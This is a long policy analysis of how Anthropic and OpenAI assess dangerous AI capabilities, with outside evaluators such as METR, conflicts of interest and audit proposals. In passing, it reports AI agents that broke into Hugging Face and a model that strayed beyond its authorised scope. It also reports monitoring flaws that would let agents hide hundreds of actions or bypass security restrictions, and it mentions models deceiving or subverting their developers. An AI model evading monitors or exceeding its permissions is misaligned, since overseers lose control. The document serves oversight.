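The survey, titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", began with a statement that staff's answers were a main input on ruling ASL-4 in or out. METR thought that stating this purpose was not wrong but could make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled ASL-4 out. The table containing the crucial question also asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, wording that suggests an answer to respondents.

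### Five follow-ups and a missing answer

Five of the 16 employees initially chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and wrote that they either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not similarly question the 11 whose answers were reassuring.

Following up only on alarming answers can correct false alarms, but it leaves mistaken reassurances uncorrected. Suppose that four of the 16 respondents believe the model meets the threshold, and that one person in five misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. On average, 5.6 people will give an alarming answer, 2.4 of them by mistake. Follow-ups can correct those 2.4, but they will miss the 0.8 people who meant to raise an alarm and ticked the reassuring box. The final count will then average 3.2 instead of four, even if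 the follow-ups put no pressure on anyone.

METR also noted that employees might feel more pressure not to give an alarming answer in conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured these five, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted the reply as a negative, telling METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered this a significant error in the original report. An accurate summary would have said that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not answer. Anthropic agreed to correct the error and restore the missing "modest", so METR also wrote an updated review without those two complaints.

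METR also doubted that staff could answer such questions accurately. It cited its own randomised trial from 2025, in which experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Because those developers overestimated the AI, the trial is a reason to distrust a survey like Anthropic's, but not to assume that its answers were too reassuring. SmarterX reports that the same 16 employees estimated their productivity gains from Opus 4.6 at between 30% and 700%, so they either used it very differently or were guessing.

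The argument had two gaps that better answers would not have fixed. The first was that Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields, such as biology, without showing that AI research would be automated first. METR thought it probably would be, but wanted an explicit argument. The second was that asking about full automation would miss the danger from partial automation. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress without replacing researchers entirely. The danger could still be serious if models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research.

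### A conclusion that METR accepted on other evidence

Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. It relied substantially on its own evaluations of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

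Anthropic's staff may therefore have been right for reasons a survey could not capture. They worked with the model every day. The company also privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it, and METR considered these meaningful extra evidence of low risk. Anthropic had also acknowledged that it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous".

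But much of the outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model in February. METR began its review in March and finished it on 27 April. Watching what happens after release is a sensible check on a danger that would build up gradually, but it cannot inform the decision to release. And if most models are safe, correctly judging one to be safe is only weak evidence that the method of judging works.

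### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for the automation of AI R&D, as described in its *Risk Report* (2026). Cotra (2026) sets out the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. The updated threshold covers the partial automation that METR said the February argument had missed.

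rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, found that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with noticeably less conviction. The public version told readers that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports how it differed from the public one. There, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

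METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risks but had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story published by KSL as *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

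"Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been Anthropic's honest best guess. But if the company put the chance that the factor had passed 2 at 40%, "not yet" would be the right verdict with an evidence threshold of 50% and the wrong one with a threshold of 10%. As in the February survey, a reader could not tell a 40% chance from a negligible one. Anthropic could have prevented this just by publishing its central estimate and the word "plausible".

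### METR's estimate for October

METR published its own estimate on the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That assessment covers a later date than the August report, and the figures in the two are easy to confuse.

| Estimate | Date it refers to | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report | July 2026 | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic, private report | July 2026 | Just below 2, plausibly more |
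| METR's overall judgment | October 2026 | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Growth in benchmark scores, main analysis | Since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Growth in benchmark scores, other assumptions about task difficulty | Since October 2025 | 1.1 to 2.9 |

If we treat the 95% interval for benchmark scores as a bell curve on a ratio scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is about 40%. That estimate is probably too precise, because the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, and METR's staff did not all agree on the overall judgment. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

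METR also had information that Anthropic lacked in July. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July and two more between August and October. According to Brinsa, a lasting change in the trend looked more plausible than a single jump because of the newer unreleased models. An assessor in July would have had more reason to suspect that the jump was temporary.

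The choice of baseline can also decide whether a model crosses the threshold. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which may have been slow for Anthropic, whereas the company's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate. If, hypothetically, scores used to rise by an average of 10 points a year and now rise by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. Measured against a fastest sustained rate of 12 points a year, it is only about 1.6 times as fast. A faster baseline makes it more likely that a real acceleration will be missed.

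It is also hard to tell how much of the change comes from AI. METR subjectively estimated the share for October at about 80%. Staff using the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this little weight. Someone who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for the computers to run it.

### Why an early warning can come before serious risk

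METR could find the risk low and still find the threshold plausibly crossed, because an early warning threshold should come before the danger. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that it had crossed the threshold, it would do this work early, but if it missed the crossing, it would have less time to do the work before more capable models arrived.

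This is a reason to act on limited evidence. If acting too late would be nine times as bad for Anthropic as acting too early, it should act once the chance that it has crossed the line reaches 10%. A company that calls 2 "plausible" presumably puts the chance at 10% or more. Anthropic could reply that announcing a crossing would do other harm, such as alarming regulators or encouraging rivals to race, which would raise the 10% figure.

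By November, Anthropic's public language had changed. Cotra reports that its share prospectus warned investors that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. The prospectus does not contradict the August report, since three months had passed. Anthropic also had a stronger incentive to warn of the risk in the prospectus, because investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk but have little reason to sue over a warning that proves unnecessary.

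Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a further report assessing Anthropic against its own policy.

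### Designations made as a precaution

Developers have also treated models as dangerous without proof that they were. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. The company could no longer rule out that the model had reached its capability threshold for biological and chemical weapons, though it had not established this.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, on whether someone could use one of the company's models to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu: "Basically, our modeling suggests that this might be possible." Anthropic's safeguards for the model included protection against theft of its weights and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) note in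 *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that Google also reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had crossed its "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks.

OpenAI has made several similar decisions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, it applied "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, again as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical". It confirmed the designation on 1 September and began a limited release two days later. The version for the general public refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

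These decisions are evidence that developers don't always wait for proof of danger, but most of them did not require the company to give up a launch. Anthropic put Opus 4 on sale the day it announced the safeguards. Suppose safeguards prevent the harm, and a firm loses 0.1 units if it applies them unnecessarily, 1 unit if it holds a model back unnecessarily, and 9 units if it misses a real danger. Its threshold for applying safeguards is then 0.1/(0.1 + 9), or about 1%, while its threshold for holding the model back is still 10%. A purely self-interested firm would therefore be quick to call a model dangerous if it could keep selling it.

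OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was probably more expensive. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the company had abandoned a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Caution served the company as well as the public, because OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and another incident would have been unusually damaging after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

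### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

After OpenAI designated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own safety framework and so violating California's new AI safety law. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

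OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It argued that the framework required those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and planned to clarify it. The company had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, but it had concluded from proxy tests and its own experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it.

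The framework's ambiguous wording gives OpenAI some defence over what the rule meant. A separate question is why the company used different standards of evidence for the same model. It acted on cyber ability because it could not rule the danger out, but took no action on autonomy because its indirect tests had not found the ability. There may be a good reason, such as much stronger evidence on autonomy, but the company applied the lower standard where safeguards were already in place and the higher one where it would have had to add more. The Midas Project also had reason to doubt the autonomy finding, since less advanced models had already done well on tests of autonomous work.

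The case shows how a company can benefit from interpreting a rule it wrote. If a regulator or another outside body had written the framework, OpenAI could still have argued for its interpretation, but someone else would have decided whether to accept it.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

A developer can also change its own rules. Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' dangerous abilities outgrew its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new document is a plan the company can change at any time.

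Anthropic argued in its defence that stopping would not help if less careful competitors carried on. This repeats the earlier argument that missing a danger matters less when a rival would cause the same harm anyway. A pledge made in advance was meant to stop a company from relying on that argument in the middle of a race.

Obsolete describes an earlier change of this kind. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would serve as warning signs. When it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, its policy had broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not those detailed tests. Anthropic said the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

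Changes to a policy are not always self-serving. In July 2026, Anthropic adopted an R&D threshold that counts acceleration as well as full automation, as METR had in effect asked. Anthropic has also slowed down since dropping its pledge. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the development of new models by six weeks and would extend the delay beyond January if it was unhappy with its progress on safety, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. A voluntary delay benefits the public as much as a promised one, but outsiders cannot rely on a developer to choose to delay again.

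### Equity and share sales

Staff at both companies receive part of their pay in equity. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026, weeks after METR finished gathering evidence there. KSL had expected that the offering could be the largest ever. These figures don't show how much any evaluator stands to gain. Anthropic has not named the 16 people who answered its survey, so outsiders cannot find out how much equity they owned.

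The size of an evaluator's shareholding matters less than how far each kind of error would lower the share price. Suppose a false alarm that delays a model would lower the price by 2%, and a miss that ends in scandal would lower it by 50%. An evaluator who cared only about her shares would raise the alarm if she put the probability of danger above 2/(2 + 50), or about 4%, whether she owned $100,000 of them or $10 million. A larger holding would increase both losses in the same proportion, though it would also make money weigh more heavily against her other concerns.

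The date she can sell has more effect. If the scandal has only a one-in-five chance of happening before she sells, her expected loss from a miss falls from 50% to 10%, and her threshold rises to 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%. Companies could reduce this problem by making evaluators hold their shares for several years after a release, or by not paying them in shares.

Equity can also influence what people say after they leave. In 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. Some people have left regardless of the money. NDTV reported that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity had vested, meaning before it was his to keep.

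Some employees inside the companies also feared that their leaders would put profits before safety. Axios reported this after interviewing more than two dozen people, and IBTimes UK summarised the report in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

### Whether developers gain by exaggerating danger

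Some critics suspect the opposite bias, that developers overstate the danger of their models. A company that calls its model dangerous is advertising how capable it is, and alarming claims may persuade governments to adopt rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a related theory, that calls to slow AI development come from a wish to limit the enormous sums companies are spending on a race none of them can win.

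There is some evidence that a reputation for taking danger seriously has commercial value, because it helps AI developers recruit researchers, for whom they compete fiercely. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He encourages them to tell the firms they turned down why, so that those firms will copy the practice.

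The theory that AI companies exaggerate danger for publicity explains general warnings much better than formal findings about their own models. A speech about the risks of AI does a company little harm, and an industry-wide slowdown would also restrain its competitors. A finding that its own model has crossed a threshold can lead to security costs, restricted sales or a cancelled launch, while competitors carry on as before. A company benefits from exaggerating such a finding only if the publicity is worth more than those losses. This is most plausible for a label such as "High" when the company can release the product anyway.

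The August report is direct evidence on whether Anthropic exaggerates its models' power, because it lets readers compare what the company told the public with what it wrote privately. Anthropic told the public less about the acceleration of its research than its private estimate supported. A company exaggerating its models' power would have made the public version more dramatic, and investors might even have welcomed the news that Anthropic's research was moving twice as fast.

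Many of the people warning about AI seem sincere. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a researcher who left Anthropic in September said those building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed. Their warnings could still be wrong, since safety work may attract people who already fear AI, but that would be a bias rather than a marketing strategy.

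### Why the cases cannot establish motive

The February survey's flaws point the same way, which could suggest a motive but does not prove one. METR's criticisms include six choices that made a reassuring result more likely: the lowest answer, the title, the heading about capabilities staff did not expect, the one-sided follow-ups, the miscounted reply and the missing "modest". If each had been an independent accident, equally likely to lean either way, the chance of all six favouring reassurance would be 1 in 64.

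However, the same few people may have written the title, the heading and the list of answers, so one assumption could explain several of these choices. METR was also looking for weaknesses in an argument that risk was low, and would have had less reason to mention choices that made the model look more dangerous. Even a real lean towards reassurance could come from a sincere belief that Opus 4.6 was nowhere near the threshold, a belief METR thinks was correct. It could equally come from haste, or from the unconscious loyalty to an employer that experiments have found in forensic experts.

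The differences between the two versions of the August report also have innocent explanations. Anthropic considers the details of its research speed commercially sensitive and thinks they could help other developers go faster, which could justify withholding the evidence. These concerns less clearly explain the use of "not yet by a factor of 2" instead of "about 2", but that wording could have resulted from either careless drafting or a wish to reassure readers.

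A developer's good conduct is also hard to interpret. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei answered a critic with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying the Mythos model and declining to sell to companies based in China. Amodei himself said that one could suggest ulterior motives for each. A company that holds back a model may be protecting the public, its reputation or its share price, and often it is protecting all three.

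In the Vioxx and glyphosate cases, courts obtained internal emails and drafts that showed who knew what and when. No comparable record is public for the AI cases. The AI cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because METR could find these faults only where a developer had published its argument and let outsiders examine the material behind it.

A stated threshold makes one kind of evasion easier to detect. Anthropic has now committed to a factor of 2 and promised to report where it stands. If its central estimate rises above 2 and it responds by changing the baseline or asking for more evidence, outsiders will have grounds to say that the number was never its real threshold, though they still won't know whether the reason was money.

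## Outside evaluators and legal duties at AI developers

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to routinely grant access like METR's by hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but belong to outside organisations. By late November both had signed agreements, but on very different terms. The law has changed less. It mostly requires developers to publish safety rules and follow them, so developers still decide for themselves how much evidence of danger is enough.

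### A pilot at OpenAI

An early trial of embedded evaluation took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have exploited one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them.

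OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in use, although METR and Redwood had not verified this. The company was expanding the system at the time, so its own staff might have found some of the flaws later. Still, two outsiders found them in about three weeks, which suggests outside testing is useful even when nobody suspects the in-house team of bias.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions. Readers therefore could not tell whether OpenAI had removed something worse than what the summary disclosed. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

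### Anthropic's three tiers

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. In October, Reuters reported that both companies, while negotiating terms, had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. According to a later Reuters story carried by CNA, Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

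Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It would instead show this information to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they could.

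Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR may publicly dispute a redaction but not reveal the redacted information. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compared the arrangement to regulators stationing permanent inspectors inside the largest banks.

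Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards.

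A company that can refuse approval can suppress a bad review, but doing so quietly is harder once the company has announced the review. Suppose half of all reviews are critical and the company blocks half of those, while a quarter of the favourable reviews never appear for innocent reasons, such as lack of time. An announced review that never appears then has a two-in-three chance of being critical. Announcing every review at the start would therefore give the public some protection even at the lowest level of access.

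### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describe what each organisation will do:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, will assess four claims. They are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
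- METR will search for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. It will choose its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have not settled the scope of a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. It will not be able to tell the public its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.
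- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns.

Under these agreements, outsiders do some of the measuring, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would include information about how test results affect release decisions. As thezvi points out, none of the four organisations is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour than the one the two agreed on.

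The terms differ most in how freely evaluators can talk to employees and how they can use the information. The entries for Apollo also draw on UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluators | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
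| Team | One researcher each, accompanied on site | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Code and documents about the monitoring system | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Material needed to assess agreed claims about specific models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff approved by OpenAI, though Apollo can suggest others |
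| Redactions | Evaluators could not disclose them | Narrowly defined, and METR can dispute them publicly | Can cover evidence behind the conclusions, and Apollo can explain their effect |
| Control over conclusions | Evaluators agreed to publish only a summary | No veto | No veto, but findings from conversations with staff need confirmation |

OpenAI has agreed not to withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable. It may still withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. These reasons are legitimate, but OpenAI itself judges whether each one applies.

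Under the rule about conversations, if an engineer told Apollo that colleagues had rerun a test until the model passed, Apollo could not publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for example from the test logs. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it is restrictive because employees are most useful for revealing things that the records leave out, and those are the hardest to establish independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

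### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

Altman said in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of this, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

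OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

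Ahmad's description and the criticism can both be accurate, because the November terms suit an evaluator who already knows what to look for. To test whether training rewarded deception, Apollo needs training data, records of what the model did, and versions of the model saved during training. OpenAI has promised much of this, and few ordinary employees may have all of it. Access to Slack would add little to such a test, but it would matter far more to someone looking for a problem that nobody had thought to put in the contract, such as staff complaining that managers had shortened a safety review.

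They still do not meet Altman's pledge in its ordinary sense. An employee can ask a colleague about an unexpected result without first getting the colleague approved. OpenAI could have described its first agreements as a limited step towards employee-like access. Instead, as thezvi notes, its announcement did not mention the pledge and presented the agreements as part of its commitments under a White House accord. He thinks the claim about the accord is plausible and welcomes both the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to.

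### The dismissed employees

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the July attack on Hugging Face. The three have since said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators. Boise State Public Radio quotes Korbak as calling Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

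OpenAI's stated reason, as thezvi summarises it, was that the employees had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

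These accounts are compatible, since the employees may have broken a confidentiality rule and also been right that the company was giving evaluators too little access. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, outsiders would need to know what information the three shared, with whom, and what the rules allowed. OpenAI needs to be able to discipline people who reveal secrets, because otherwise it would have to give evaluators even less access.

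But even if the dismissals were fully justified, they could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators. An employee who is unsure whether a fact is confidential has little to gain by mentioning it and could lose her job. Apollo's researchers will depend on such people for context. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing a clear list of what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

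### The evidence missing from METR's November report

METR's November report on Anthropic is the most detailed recent example of what outsiders can learn with extensive access. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed employees, and saw information about training, computing power and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic itself had published a speed-up of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR said its benchmark figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

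The length of the assessment mattered too. METR's understanding of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, and METR was still not confident in its conclusion. If METR had stayed for only a few weeks, it might have published one of the views it later abandoned. The same concern applies to Transluce's six-week engagement at OpenAI, although that engagement's subject is narrower.

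Readers of the report saw much less evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

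METR's report gives a central estimate, a range and some of the benchmark results, so readers can still apply their own thresholds to the estimate. But they cannot check whether another competent team would have interpreted the hidden evidence differently.

Anthropic co-founder McCandlish acknowledged in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Besides the commercial reasons for them, he argued that helping other developers go faster would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, and it may be impossible to share the evidence with the public in any form without also informing competitors.

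However, a reader cannot tell whether a particular redaction was made for commercial or safety reasons, because keeping a dangerous technique from rivals also protects Anthropic's lead over them. Neither reason would prevent Anthropic from showing the unredacted report to a regulator or a second evaluator bound by confidentiality, since, unlike publication, this would not give competitors instructions. The regulator or evaluator could then tell the public whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions and whether each redaction was necessary.

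McCandlish also said that this assessment began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so the report does not show how the October terms will work. Those terms allow only narrowly defined redactions, which should leave more of the evidence in future reports. How much remains will depend largely on the definitions. Anthropic cites information about training and computing power as examples of commercially sensitive material, and METR needed both to judge how fast the company was moving. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has promised to describe the scope, access and limits of its embedded work.

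### Who chooses and supports the evaluators

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Barring equity removes a conflict of interest that many of Anthropic's own staff have. Operational independence is harder to achieve, because METR can study Anthropic's unreleased models only if Anthropic keeps giving it access, and it needs the company's computers to do the work. Even an evaluator who cares only about public safety might soften a criticism this year to keep access she expects to be more important next year.

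METR is a nonprofit that seeks donations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided it with access and tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of their models. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Losing the tokens would therefore affect its other work, even though they are not a fee for a particular verdict. A shared fund could buy the same computing time without leaving METR reliant on each company's goodwill.

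Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to developers. Faculty, one of Anthropic's evaluators, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services based on Anthropic's models. Accenture would lose business if its clients stopped trusting those models. The rule on financial dependence ought to cover this sort of interest, though the interest does not mean that Faculty's tests will be lenient.

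Goodfire's position is harder to interpret. Thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could do more good independently. Having refused, Goodfire does not seem desperate to please OpenAI, but the owners of a small company would also know that a good working relationship could lead to another offer. We can't infer much about the quality of Goodfire's analysis from either interpretation, and the analysis mainly serves OpenAI's researchers anyway.

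Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, which Reuters says experts see as a threat to independence. Both chose METR, which has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, so they have not simply chosen the most agreeable organisation. The greater concern is that a developer could keep a critical evaluator for one assessment and quietly give the next to someone else.

### Proposals for auditing developers

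*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed a more formal system. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. The paper defines an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also compare the company's systems and practices with relevant standards. Such audits would cover more than most of OpenAI's November agreements, which focus on particular models and tests.

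The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. Higher levels require more access and rely less on the company's word. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system with limited time and access, much as outside testers have often done. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously and can detect deliberate deception, which would make the results reliable enough to support an international treaty.

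Labels like these would help readers interpret a favourable audit. If Apollo reports that it found no attempts at subversion, a reader needs to know whether it searched all of OpenAI's internal records or only those the company supplied. A published level would be a concise way to show this. It would not show how hard the auditors tried to draw out a dangerous ability, so two audits at the same level could still differ greatly in how often they miss one.

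Brundage and colleagues also address the auditors' own interests. They propose limiting companies' ability to shop for the auditor likely to be most lenient, finding alternatives to having the audited company pay auditors directly, and having someone oversee the auditors.

An example shows why choosing auditors and paying them need separate rules. Suppose five auditors would hold a model back if the chance of danger exceeded 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and all five put the chance for a new model at 3%. An auditor assigned at random would have a 60% chance of holding the model back. If the company chooses, it can pick one of the two who would approve release. As with the pollution audits in Gujarat, central payment alone would not solve this problem.

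Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified evaluators. AI developers also reasonably object to admitting someone they do not trust with their secrets. As a compromise, an independent body could keep a list of approved auditors and assign them for fixed terms, letting each developer reject one or two for stated reasons. The same body could investigate complaints and compare auditors' past verdicts with what later happened.

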